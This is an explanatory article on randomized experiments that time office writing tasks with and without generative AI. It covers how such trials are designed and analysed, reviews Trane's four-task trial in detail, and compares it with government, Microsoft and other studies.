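# Experiments on how much generative AI speeds up routine writing

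## How does an experiment measure the time AI saves on writing?

Timed writing experiments measure how much faster people finish office writing, such as an email or a summary, when they are allowed to use generative AI. Researchers have run them since early 2023, mostly with short assignments. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the experiments on AI and work and found that more than 70% used simple, well-defined tasks. It put the productivity gains in controlled trials at roughly 20% to 60%, depending on the context.

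The tool in these trials is a text generator, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next and writes an answer by repeating such predictions. The user types a prompt, which is a request in ordinary language, often with material attached, such as an article to summarise. The program returns a draft within seconds. The user can then paste it into an email or a document and edit it or leave it as it is.

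### Random assignment, a fixed task and a clock

Researchers randomly assign participants to an AI group, which may use the tool, or a control group, which may not. Everyone does the same task, and the researchers time each participant. The time saving is the percentage by which the AI group's time is shorter than the control group's. If the control group typically takes 20 minutes and the AI group 15, the time saving is 25%.

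Researchers have to assign access to AI at random because people who choose to use it differ from people who don't. Suppose the keenest users in an office are also its quickest writers, and take 8 minutes to write an email that takes their colleagues 12. Even if the tool saved no time, comparing users with non-users would show a time saving of 33%. The economist John List calls this gap selection bias. In *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (2025), he defines it as the difference that would have existed between the two groups without the treatment, and shows that random assignment brings it to zero on average. In any single trial, one group can still end up with more fast writers by luck, especially if the groups are small.

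In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang describe a 2023 trial in which 453 professionals all did one task before the AI group received the chatbot ChatGPT. This let them check whether the two groups happened to differ in speed before either had the chatbot. The control group averaged 26.1 minutes on that first task and the future AI group 26.6. They also had the control group sign up for an unrelated piece of software, so that both groups had to register for something.

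Experiments can randomly assign only people who agree to take part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI, and its newer data in early 2026 suggested a speed-up. But The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that the programmers who gain most from AI are now unlikely to join a study in which they might have to work without it. If the same happens with office writers, new trials will tend to understate the time AI saves.

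The measured time depends on the rules for starting and stopping the clock. Freeman, Arriola and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Task Specific Productivity Improvements*, gave 63 office workers a web survey that recorded the time each person spent on each page, so the clock stopped when the participant moved on, regardless of the quality of the text. Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, set a stricter rule in a trial of an AI design tool made by their employer, Figma. A moderator started the timer when the participant signalled and stopped it only after checking that the finished design matched a reference image, so the measured time included fixing mistakes.

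Some participants never finish, so they have no completion time. On the hardest of the three design tasks, participants with AI were about 20 percentage points more likely to finish than those without. The AI group's average time therefore probably included slower people, while similar people in the control group didn't finish and weren't counted. This would make the time saved look smaller than it was.

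### Different people, or the same people twice

The trials by Noy and Zhang, Freeman and colleagues and Stewart and colleagues compare different people with and without the tool, which makes them between-group experiments. The alternative is to have each person work both ways and compare the two times. That takes far fewer participants, because each person's own speed cancels out when one time is subtracted from the other. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the formula:

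N(same people) = N(different people) × (1 − ρ) / 2

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's times on the two tasks. It is 0 if the time on one task doesn't help predict the time on the other, and 1 if it predicts the other time exactly. When ρ is 0, a trial that needs 128 people in separate groups needs 64 if each person works both with and without AI. When ρ is 0.7, it needs about 20.

When the same people write both with and without AI, the first round can affect the second. People get quicker with practice or slower with fatigue, and someone who has just read a set of instructions written by a chatbot may copy its layout when writing the next set without AI. Nobody can summarise the same article twice as if it were new, so the researcher needs a second article, which may be easier or harder than the first. Varying the order across participants helps with practice and fatigue, but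 it doesn't undo what a person has learned from the tool.

List illustrates how large such carryover can be with an experiment on attitudes to lying. Participants judged a car salesman's lie that cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000. Of the people who saw only one version, 36% called the $250 lie very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both. Most of the writing trials avoid this problem by using separate groups, which requires recruiting more people. Noy and Zhang combined the two approaches by keeping separate groups but measuring how much each person's time changed between the first task and the second.

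### Being offered the tool and using it

Some people in an AI group ignore the tool, and some in a control group use it in secret. In Noy and Zhang's trial, 80% of the AI group used ChatGPT on the second task, as did about 10% to 20% of the control group. Assignment therefore raised usage by 60 to 70 percentage points rather than the full 100.

Researchers usually compare the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not each person used the tool. This gives the effect of access, also called the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between people offered the tool and people not offered it. Moving people who were offered the tool but didn't use it into the control group would reintroduce selection bias, because they chose not to use it.

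The effect of having access to AI is generally smaller than the effect of using it, because some people with access don't use it. Contractor and Reyes (2026) report both effects in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, then tested what they had learned. About 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, and almost none of the others did. Access raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points. Dividing 7.2 by 0.7 gives a little over 10, close to the 10.4 points they estimate for actual use. The division assumes that permission had no effect on students who didn't use AI, and the result describes only students who used AI because they were allowed to.

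The more useful figure depends on the decision. A company that buys a licence for all its staff can't make everyone use the tool well, or at all, so the effect of access is closer to the time it will save. A writer who already intends to use the tool will care more about the effect of use.

Secret use of AI in the control group is harder to deal with because the researcher may not see it. Contractor and Reyes put two proctors in each room and had the software capture the essay window periodically to catch large blocks of text that appeared all at once. Freeman and colleagues blocked pasting in the control group's version of their survey. A participant could still have retyped a chatbot's answer, though the team found no case of it.

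### Why researchers report medians

Writing times have a lopsided distribution. Nobody can take less than zero seconds, but often a few people take much longer than the rest, sometimes several times as long, as Rummel (2017) explains in *Beyond Average*, a study of task times in software tests. They misread the instructions, start again or get stuck on a sentence. Such delays often multiply the time a task takes rather than adding a fixed amount. *Analyzing lognormal data* (Motulsky, Head and Clarke, 2025) illustrates this kind of effect with a value of 10 that chance either doubles or halves. Doubling adds 10 and halving takes away only 5, so after many such steps the high values lie much further from the middle than the low ones.

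In Stewart and colleagues' first design task, the average time was 11 minutes 23 seconds, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 8 minutes 5 seconds. The times can't have followed a bell curve, because about 8% of participants would then have had negative times.

Many trials report the median time, which is the time of the middle person, because a few very slow people can raise the average a lot. If five writers take 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18 minutes, their average is 6 minutes, which is longer than four of the five needed. The median is 3 minutes, and it would still be 3 if the slowest writer took an hour. *Reactive Writers* (2026), for example, reports an experiment with an assistant that suggests text as people write. The median participant spent 213 seconds on a short essay with the assistant and 237 without it, a saving of about 10%.

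The median will miss much of the benefit if AI mainly helps people who are stuck, and an employer pays for those slow hours as well as the typical ones. Stewart and colleagues instead analysed the logarithms of the times. This reduces the influence of very long times while still using everyone's result, and it suits questions about percentages because equal ratios become equal distances on a logarithmic scale.

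Rank tests go further and discard the times. In the Mann–Whitney test, the most common of them, the researcher ranks all participants from fastest to slowest and keeps only the ranks. If the slowest participant took an hour and the second slowest took 12 minutes, they are still only one rank apart. The researcher then tests whether a random member of one group is as likely to be slower as to be faster than a random member of the other. As *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* points out, the common description of this as a test of medians holds only if the two distributions have the same shape. Otherwise the test can detect a difference in spread even when the medians are equal.

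### P-values and confidence intervals

Two random groups will almost never have identical times, even if the tool doesn't save any time. A p-value of 0.03 means that if AI made no difference, and the calculation's other assumptions held, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up in 3% of such experiments. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

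The calculation of a p-value assumes that the tool does nothing, so a p-value of 0.03 doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that the tool does nothing. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this misreading among the common errors. They also warn against treating a p-value above 0.05 as proof of no effect. In a small trial, random variation can hide even a large saving.

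The result also depends on how the data are analyzed. Motulsky and colleagues generated artificial data with a long tail, in which one group's true typical value was four times the other's. A standard test that assumes a bell curve gave a p-value of 0.22, while the same test on the logarithms of the data gave 0.015.

A confidence interval is usually more informative, because it gives a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a sound experiment many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. In the artificial data, the interval for the ratio ran from 1.2 to 6.9, which includes the true value of 4 but is very wide. For the design trial, Stewart and colleagues estimate a saving of about 15 minutes over the three tasks together, and their standard error implies an interval of roughly 9 to 21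 minutes. Any single interval may be one of the 5% that miss the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people interpret statistics, reports that a high proportion of readers tend to overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value.

### From time saved to output per hour

A time saving and a rise in output per hour describe the same change, but the percentages differ, sometimes by a lot. If a task took T minutes and AI saves a fraction s of that time, the task now takes T × (1 − s) minutes, so the number of tasks that fit into an hour is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

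| Time saving | New time for a 30-minute task | Output per hour, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29.1 minutes | 1.03 times |
| 40% | 18 minutes | 1.67 times |
| 69% | 9.3 minutes | 3.2 times |

The 3% and 69% are Freeman and colleagues' results for an email and a summary, respectively, and the 40% is Noy and Zhang's result for longer professional writing. The two measures are nearly equal when savings are small but diverge quickly as savings grow, because the conversion divides by the time remaining. The conversion assumes that the extra texts are as good as the earlier ones and that the worker has more of the same task to do.

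Reports often list time savings and gains in output per hour side by side without converting them to the same measure. Stewart and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, cite a 55% cut in the time for a programming task, a 15% rise in the customer problems that support agents solve per hour, and a 25% rise in completed programming tasks. The last two are equivalent to time savings of about 13% and 20%, and the first is equivalent to a rise of about 120% in output per hour.

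Loose wording can also make a reported time saving ambiguous. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, estimated that people complete healthcare assistance tasks "90% more quickly" and reported "time savings of 56%" for hardware problems. The first phrase could mean a 90% time saving, which would multiply output per hour by 10, or a 90% increase in speed, which would multiply it by 1.9 and save about 47% of the time.

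The measured time saving also depends on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) separates AI's effect on the tasks people did before they had it from its effect on the tasks they do now. It argues that the second effect is usually at least as large, because people divide their time differently once AI speeds up some tasks more than others. Participants in an experiment with a fixed task can't make that change.

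### Other ways to measure the saving

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) uses telemetry, the usage records that software collects automatically, to compare the weekly hours that workers with and without an AI tool spend on email. In a diary study, workers write down what they did during the day and how long each activity took, with or without AI. Surveys ask workers to estimate the time saved themselves. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), their answers averaged a 1.9% reduction in time across 156 work activities.

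## What did the four-task office experiment find?

In April 2024, Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, tested whether its own AI assistant helped staff write faster. Freeman and colleagues gave 63 employees four short writing tasks. Of these employees, 32 could paste text into their answers, and so could use the assistant's drafts, while the other 31 had to type. The group that could paste took almost as long as the other group to write an email, but less than a third as long to write a summary.

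All seven authors worked for Trane. The company had built the assistant in autumn 2023 and opened it to its 40,000-plus employees. The assistant used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 but ran on a Microsoft cloud platform with safeguards for confidential material, because after press reports of leaks, many firms no longer wanted their staff to use public chatbots.

A firm with such a tool can count how often people use it, but the count doesn't show how much time they save. According to Freeman and colleagues, the usual solution is to take a percentage from published research and apply it to every task done with the tool. They attribute figures of up to 54% to Noy and Zhang, but Noy and Zhang's trial found a time saving of 40%. The Trane team instead timed several common tasks separately.

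### The participants

The first participants were attending a company data conference at the headquarters in Davidson, North Carolina. They used their own laptops in reserved rooms, where a monitor explained how to open the survey and answered questions. Later the team emailed the survey to volunteers elsewhere in the company, who could ask for help by email or chat. The trial ran from 15 to 30 April.

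The participants' median age was 42. Almost all had a college degree, and nearly half had a graduate degree. Most worked in data and analytics or in project management, and seven were interns or junior staff. Many already used the assistant at least once a week, which the survey labelled "Beginner". "Expert" meant someone who also used AI models through a programming interface. The results therefore apply best to highly educated office staff who already know the tool.

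### The four tasks

Freeman and colleagues chose tasks that anyone in the company could do without special knowledge.

- **Email.** Participants asked their supervisor for approval to attend a "Data Analytics Summit" and gave three reasons. Those at the data conference may have written a similar request not long before.
- **Summary.** Participants summarised a 323-word text on generative AI. Its five paragraphs ran from the first experiments in the 1950s and 1960s to current uses in art and marketing, and ended with concerns about misuse.
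- **Instructions.** Participants explained how to address a letter for postage.
- **Outline.** Participants outlined a presentation on the major events of their last trip. The assistant had no record of the trip, so participants had to type in the events or accept invented ones.

None of the task descriptions specified a length or quality standard. The survey recorded the time spent on each page, so the AI group's times included switching to the assistant, writing a prompt, waiting for the answer and transferring it to the survey.

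### The times

| Task | Median without pasting | Median with pasting | Time saving | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 211 seconds | 204 seconds | 3.3% | 0.915 |
| Summary | 248 seconds | 77 seconds | 69.0% | 8.73 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Instructions | 133 seconds | 72 seconds | 45.9% | 1.06 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outline | 141 seconds | 106 seconds | 24.8% | 0.062 |

The savings were small in absolute terms because the tasks were short. The median time fell by 7 seconds for the email, 35 for the outline, 61 for the instructions and 171 for the summary. The summary accounts for 62% of the sum of these differences, so an average across the four tasks would depend heavily on how often people write summaries.

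Individual times varied widely. In the control group, a quarter of participants finished the email within 87 seconds and another quarter needed more than 542. In the AI group, those times were 83 and 511 seconds, so the two groups were close at both ends as well as in the middle. For the summary, the corresponding times were 128 and 355 seconds without pasting, and 29 and 210 seconds with it.

Slow writers may have gained most on the instructions, and fast writers on the outline. For the instructions, the time at the faster quartile fell by 22%, from 41 to 32 seconds, while the time at the slower quartile fell by 64%, from 352 to 128. For the outline, the time at the faster quartile fell by 64%, from 80 to 29 seconds, and the time at the slower quartile fell by 6%, from 445 to 419. But only about eight people in each group lie beyond each quartile, so a few unusual participants could have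 produced either pattern.

Freeman and colleagues compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney rank test and set the threshold for significance at 0.05. The differences for the summary and the instructions were clearly significant. If the tool made no difference, a gap as large as the one for the summary would occur less than once in a million trials. The difference for the email was far from significant, though the results varied so much that a trial of this size could have missed a moderate saving. The outline narrowly missed the threshold. The researchers suggest that readers could treat it as significant anyway, but that would defeat the purpose of setting a threshold. The trial gives some evidence of a saving on the outline, but much weaker evidence than for the summary or the instructions.

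The published test results also imply that the tests didn't include all 63 people. The test pairs each control participant with each AI participant, and the test statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the person from one particular group was slower. Groups of 31 and 32 people make 992 pairs, so U should be about 496 if the tool has no effect on speed. The reported U for the email is 426.5, which would give a p-value of about 0.34 with everyone included. The reported p-value of 0.915 fits only if the test covered about 59 people. The same calculation gives 53 to 56 people for the other tasks. The team probably removed incomplete responses.

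With those smaller numbers, U also gives the chance that a random person who could paste was faster than a random person from the other group. That chance was about 90% on the summary, 84% on the instructions and 65% on the outline. On the email it was about 50%, as one would expect if the assistant made no difference.

### How the result has aged

The assistant ran on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613, a version of GPT-3.5. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, this version left OpenAI's own service on 13 September 2024, and the shutdown date for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo models is 23 October 2026.

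Newer models probably save more time. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions with one of 13 language models or with none. Each year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. If the same rate applied to the Trane tasks, a model three years newer would cut the AI group's median time from 77 seconds to about 60 for the summary and from 204 to about 159 for the email. AI would then save about 25% of the time on the email.

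This is a rough extrapolation. The tasks in Merali's experiment took around 25 minutes without AI, and the model may matter less for a three-minute email, where reading the request and switching windows take up a larger share of the time. Still, the 3.3% figure comes from an early tool and may no longer hold for email in general.

### What the team randomised

The team randomly gave each participant a link to one of two versions of the survey, one that accepted pasted text and one that blocked it. The results therefore show the effect of being allowed to paste from the assistant, but don't directly show the effect of using it.

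Participants who could paste were free to ignore the assistant and type their own answers, and Freeman and colleagues don't report how many did. Most people probably used it at least for the email, since the median email in the AI group had 355 words and few people could compose and type that much in 204 seconds. It is therefore unlikely that the time saving on email was small because most of the group ignored the assistant.

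Later experiments recorded AI use directly. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem. They built an assistant based on GPT-4.1 into the AI group's survey page and stored every conversation, so they could tell that 84% of the group used it. Access to the assistant cut the average time, about 10.5 minutes, by 1.0 minute for participants with less education and by 1.5 minutes for those with more.

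Cruces and colleagues also checked whether people in the control group had secretly used AI. The survey recorded when people left the page, and it saved a copy of their answer every minute so the researchers could look for traces of chatbot text and sudden jumps in length. They estimated that 13% of the control group had used AI, even though the instructions forbade outside help.

The Trane team found no control participant who had retyped the assistant's answer, but blocking paste alone is a weak safeguard. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 720 online workers to summarise medical abstracts and used a classifier to estimate how many of the summaries came from AI. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 24.1% when the survey blocked copying and pasting, a difference well within the margin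 of error. It fell to 15.8% when the researchers also asked people not to use AI.

Secret use was probably less common at Trane. The online workers earned money for each task and worked unobserved, while many of the Trane employees sat in a room with someone monitoring them. Retyping a long answer would also have taken time. But no one was watching the volunteers who received the survey by email.

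The measured saving would be too small if some people in the AI group didn't use the assistant or some in the control group did. The paste block could make it too large, because it also stopped the control group from pasting text that didn't come from AI. People might normally copy a name or phrase from the article into a summary, or draft an email in another program and paste it in, but the control group couldn't. Some of the saving could therefore come from being able to paste at all, particularly on the summary, where the source text was already on the screen. A third group that could paste but had no AI would have separated the two effects.

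Unlike Noy and Zhang's trial, this one had no first task without AI, so the team couldn't check whether the two groups were equally fast to begin with. The small difference on the email is slight evidence that they were, since a group of much faster writers should have finished it sooner. But if the AI group was slower to begin with, a real saving from AI on the email could have hidden that.

### Age and speed

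Freeman and colleagues also examined whether older employees worked faster. They used age as a stand-in for experience and compared it with completion time for each task in each group. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is −1 if the older of any two participants was always faster and 1 if the older was always slower. A value near 0 means age doesn't help predict who was faster.

Seven of the eight correlations were between about −0.18 and 0.18. Chance alone often produces values of that size in a group of about 30 people. The exception was −0.41 for the control group's instructions, which would mean that older people wrote them faster, but one such value among eight isn't surprising even if age has no effect.

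The correlations also changed a lot when the team removed extreme times. The −0.41 correlation shrank to −0.16. For the control group's summaries, the correlation went from 0.18 to −0.21, so older people now appeared faster. For the AI group's instructions, it went from 0.09 to −0.91, an almost perfect ordering by age. Removing a few extreme times should rarely change a rank correlation that much, because it depends only on the order of the times. The −0.91 may be a misprint for −0.091.

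The trend lines drawn through the full data contain a clearer error. The slopes listed for age are identical to those for word count, and they fit the word counts much better. For the control group's emails, the line predicts 221 seconds for the median email of 81 words, close to the actual median time of 211 seconds. For a participant of the median age, it predicts only 94 seconds. The table for age therefore seems to contain the wrong numbers.

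After the team removed the extreme times, the lines sloped downward for all tasks in both groups, and more steeply in the control group. Taken at face value, the slopes mean that older employees were faster and younger ones gained more from the assistant. The team suggests that older staff have more practice at routine writing. They conclude that age influenced completion time, especially for summaries without the assistant, but the correlation for those summaries changed sign.

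Age is also an imperfect measure of experience, since a 50-year-old may be new to office work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, which relies on workers' own estimates, used years of experience instead. Workers with 20 years less experience saved 1.92 percentage points more time. A trial with about 30 people in each group has almost no chance of detecting a difference that small.

### The authors' conclusions

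Freeman and colleagues concluded that the time saving depends strongly on the task. They argued that an assistant adds steps to a simple task and is more useful when people have to keep a lot of information in mind, such as when summarising a long text. They also found that the AI group wrote longer answers, which an AI grader scored slightly higher. They warned that coworkers might need more time to read these longer answers.

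The first conclusion matters for the company-wide estimates that prompted the trial. A firm that assumed a 54% saving on 1,000 emails taking 211 seconds each would estimate that the assistant saved about 32 hours, while the difference between the Trane medians gives about 2 hours. For summaries, the same assumption would underestimate the saving.

The paper acknowledges that its sample of 63 people was small and might not capture the full variation in times, length and quality. It nevertheless argues that the participants were diverse enough that the results "may not vary significantly" in a larger group. Its description of the participants gives little support for this, since nearly all had degrees and most worked in data or project management. The paper suggests that recruiting at a data conference may explain the high level of education and the number of regular users. It also notes that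 the company had only recently adopted the tool, and recommends repeating the trial after a year, when more people would have made the tool part of their routine.

### Coding and translation

The team left out coding and translation because only some employees had the necessary skills. But more than 55% of all prompts to the assistant at Trane concerned code, so the four tasks can't show how much time it saved the company overall, even if each measurement is accurate.

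Results from other studies conflict, so they don't fill the gap on coding. Freeman and colleagues cite one study in which programmers finished 56% faster with AI and another that found errors in 52% of AI-assisted code. METR (2026) reports that experienced programmers were slower with AI in 2025, and considers its newer data unreliable. The Trane paper recommended a separate trial with analysts and engineers who write some code but aren't full-time developers.

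In an earlier paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised the translators' speed by 12.3%, and the gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

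## Do other experiments find the same gap between tasks?

Several other experiments have timed more than one office task with the same AI tool. Their results allow a fairer comparison between tasks than separate trials with different tools, participants and timing rules. In most of these experiments, AI saved a lot of time on summarising or explaining documents. The time saved on email varied more, from almost none, as at Trane, to more than a third.

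### Watched tasks at a UK government department

The figures closest to Trane's come from the UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). In late 2024, the department used 1,000 licences to pilot M365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. In February and March 2025, its researchers watched 11 employees do short fictional tasks, six with Copilot and five without.

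Each person did two linked tasks. Three Copilot users and two non-users summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email giving senior staff the results. Three other users and three non-users analysed a made-up dataset in Excel, then presented the findings on a PowerPoint slide. Everyone worked alone, sharing their screen and thinking aloud, and the researchers used the recordings to time the tasks. A researcher who didn't know which outputs came from Copilot users scored each one from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for quality, which covered tone, formatting and presentation.

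| Task | Average time with Copilot | Average time without | Time saving | Accuracy (with / without) | Quality (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 3% | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Summary of two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 70% | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 42% | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Excel analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | −22% | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Before rounding, the savings on the email and the summary are 2.8% and 69.6%, compared with 3.3% and 69.0% at Trane. No task at Trane closely matches the slide. Copilot users finished the slide much sooner, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy against a perfect 5, so the two groups' times aren't for work of equal quality.

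Because the tasks came in pairs, the time for one may depend on how people did the other. Before starting the email, non-users had spent about 42 minutes on the two reports, and Copilot users less than 13. The non-users probably knew the reports better by then, and the Copilot users may have had to do some of that reading while writing the email. The two tasks together took about 20 minutes with Copilot and 49 without, a saving of 59%. In the other pair, Copilot users took longer on the Excel analysis, which offset more than half of the time they saved on the slide and left a saving of 8% for the pair.

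### How much the match with Trane is worth

The department didn't assign Copilot at random. About 70% of the licences went to volunteers, and the non-users were colleagues whom licence holders had named as similar in role and grade. The Copilot users may already have been quicker, or keener on the tool.

With so few people, one person can also change the result. If one of the two non-users had taken a minute longer over the email, the saving would have been 9% instead of 3%. If the same person had taken a minute less, Copilot users would have appeared 4% slower. The result for the summary is less sensitive to one person's time, since the saving would still have been 60% if one non-user had needed 20 minutes less.

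Even if everyone in one group had been faster than everyone in the other, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant in the rank test that Freeman and colleagues used at Trane. Five people can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in ten ways. The group of three contains the three fastest people in one of these and the three slowest in another. If Copilot had no effect, the chance of such a complete separation would therefore be two in ten, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.2. With three people in each group, it is 0.1.

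Some of the averages may rest on even fewer people. The Copilot scores for the Excel analysis and the slide's accuracy both average 1.5. Three whole-number scores can't average 1.5, so these probably come from two people, unless the assessor gave half points. The department advises treating these results with caution.

The match to within a percentage point is therefore largely luck. Two studies this imprecise would usually differ by much more, even if the tools had the same effect. The department's figures give some support to the order of the tasks, since they come from another tool, another kind of employer and a much longer summary, but they provide very little evidence for the exact percentages.

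### Microsoft's own trials

Microsoft's researchers have tested Copilot on larger groups. *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts* (Cambon, Hecht and colleagues, 2023) brings together the first results. The researchers declare a conflict of interest because they work for Microsoft and studied its products. They also say that they mostly chose tasks on which they expected the tool to do well, and that the overall gain in speed is likely to be much smaller than in their results.

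For the common-task study, the team hired 147 freelancers through the website Upwork and randomly gave some of them Copilot. The participants looked up information in emails and on a company intranet, wrote some content and summarised a meeting. Copilot saved 12 minutes on average. Technical faults disrupted some functions of the pre-release software, which may have reduced the saving.

In a related trial, 163 freelancers answered questions about a simulated company's files, emails and calendar. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity* (Edelman, Ngwe and Peng, 2023) reports that the AI group was significantly faster in both trials, even after accounting for accuracy.

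The missed-meeting study found the largest time saving. Cambon and colleagues gave 57 Microsoft employees the recording and transcript of a scripted 35-minute meeting about planning a team trip. The employees then wrote an email of 200 to 300 words summarising what they had missed. The 33 with Copilot took about a quarter as long as the others, though their emails contained slightly fewer of the meeting's details. Microsoft had introduced Copilot division by division, so the two groups came largely from different parts of the company, and some of the time difference could reflect differences in their work or skills.

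The saving on this task was close to Trane's figure for a summary, even though the task was to write an email. Much of the work was finding out what had happened at the meeting. Watching the whole recording at normal speed would have taken 35 minutes. By contrast, the Trane employees who asked to attend a conference had only the request itself to read.

*Measuring the impact of AI tools on worker productivity through lab experiments* (Edelman, Farach and colleagues, 2024) reports separate results for four tasks in a later Microsoft trial. Participants prepared the launch of a fictional gaming laptop using either Microsoft Office alone or Office with Copilot, assigned at random.

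| Task | How much faster with Copilot |
|---|---|
| Write a blog post of 400 to 500 words announcing the laptop | 65.4% |
| Propose ten product names | 43.7% |
| Analyse a customer survey in Excel | 30.5% |
| Find information in earlier market research | −0.7% |
| All four tasks | 42.8% |

Here, "27% faster" probably means that a task took 27% less time. The same slides use that figure for an information retrieval trial, and Cambon and colleagues report that Copilot users took between 26% and 73% of the other group's time across their studies. The 73% fits a time saving of 27%. If the figures were increases in speed instead, the blog post's 65.4% would be a time saving of only 40%.

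The gap between the best and worst task is about 66 percentage points, the same as at Trane, even though the tool's own maker selected the tasks. Edelman and colleagues say they wanted typical office tasks but also chose them to match specific functions of the tool. They also say the results don't directly measure productivity gains for workers or firms.

The order of the tasks is less consistent. Copilot saved no time on looking up market research, although it had saved time on looking up information in the earlier trial. On Excel work, Microsoft's participants were 30.5% faster and 10.9% more accurate with Copilot, while the department's Copilot users were slower and less accurate. The department's result comes from only six people, so it deserves less weight, but the tasks differed too. One sample question in Microsoft's survey task was how many respondents had named the screen as their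 favourite feature, which has a single correct answer. The department asked for a descriptive analysis that people could present to senior staff.

Microsoft also lists trials in particular professions. Its own legal staff worked 32% faster, marketing staff at Unilever finished a brief 42% faster, and Visa employees analysed a merger or acquisition 54% faster. Each trial had different participants, so the differences between these figures could be due to the tasks or the people.

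### Larger trials outside Microsoft

*No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) reports the clearest counterexample to Trane's result for email. In this online experiment from July 2023, 1,041 British adults who already had a ChatGPT account received the same three tasks. A random subset were encouraged to use ChatGPT, and the rest were told not to use AI.

| Task | Median without encouragement | Median with encouragement | Time saving |
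|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a harsh email full of mistakes | 263 seconds | 182 seconds | 31% |
| Assess how persuasive two opposing texts are | 287 seconds | 132 seconds | 54% |
| Answer three questions about a complex text | 272 seconds | 213 seconds | 22% |

The groups' average times differed significantly on all three tasks. With more than 500 people in each group, these estimates are much more precise than Trane's or the department's. They measure the effect of encouraging people to use AI, which between two thirds and three quarters of the encouraged group reported doing on each task. When Haslberger and colleagues excluded everyone who had gone against their instructions, the average time savings rose to 37%, 58% and 27%. The exclusions mean that this comparison is no longer randomized, but the tasks ranked in the same order by time saved.

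The email task came second here, ahead of a task that required close reading. This complicates the Trane team's conclusion that AI helps most when people have to keep a lot of information in mind. The email task was also easier to hand over to ChatGPT than Trane's, because participants already had the full text and could ask for corrections, while the Trane employees had to supply their own reasons for attending a conference. The two results are compatible if rewriting an email and composing one count as separate tasks.

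The Central Bank of Ireland tested a newer model, GPT-4o, on 143 of its staff (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*). Participants chose either a document task or a data task and were then randomly assigned to work with or without AI. On the document task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's financial report in an average of 33 minutes with AI and 50 without, a saving of 34%. On the data task, AI did not significantly change the time taken, and it lowered scores by 12%.

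Participants timed themselves, which is less reliable than a recording. The document task also had a 60-minute limit. If the limit cut short more people in the control group than in the AI group, the true saving was larger than 34%. Staff chose their task, so those who worked on documents may have differed from those who worked on data. The trial therefore measures the effect of AI within each task better than it measures the difference between the tasks.

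In a pilot with a model released in early 2025, AI saved time on only one of four tasks. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reports in *AI and the future of work* that it recruited 500 people online and set tasks based on activities common to many occupations. AI cut the time participants took to interpret information for others, the task closest to summarising, by 42%. It had no significant effect on the time they took to monitor a process, draft technical specifications or plan work, though it raised quality scores by 22% for monitoring and 23% for technical drafting.

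Across all four tasks, the AI Security Institute reports that the AI group scored 25% higher and earned 61% more points per minute. That works out to roughly 22% less time, but the sample was too small to distinguish the time difference from chance. The institute calls its estimates highly uncertain and is preparing a larger set of tasks.

### Email replies on a phone

*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) reports an experiment on answering emails on a phone, where typing is slow. Participants took 3.20 minutes on average to reply by hand and 2.03 minutes when AI drafted the whole message, a saving of 37%. The number of keystrokes fell from 322 to 147. With a different design, in which people tapped sentences in the email they had received and responded to those, the average was 2.95 minutes, only 8% less than by hand.

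The time saved on an email also depends on how much of the text the tool writes. The saving is probably larger on a phone than on a computer, because each keystroke that AI replaces takes longer. In Cruces and colleagues' email experiment, access to AI reduced the time taken by roughly 10% to 14%.

### Newer models and legal writing

None of these trials separately timed an email, a summary and a longer draft written with a 2026 model. The ranking of these tasks by time saved could have changed since the trials, and some of the more recent experiments, mostly with law students, give partial evidence on whether it has.

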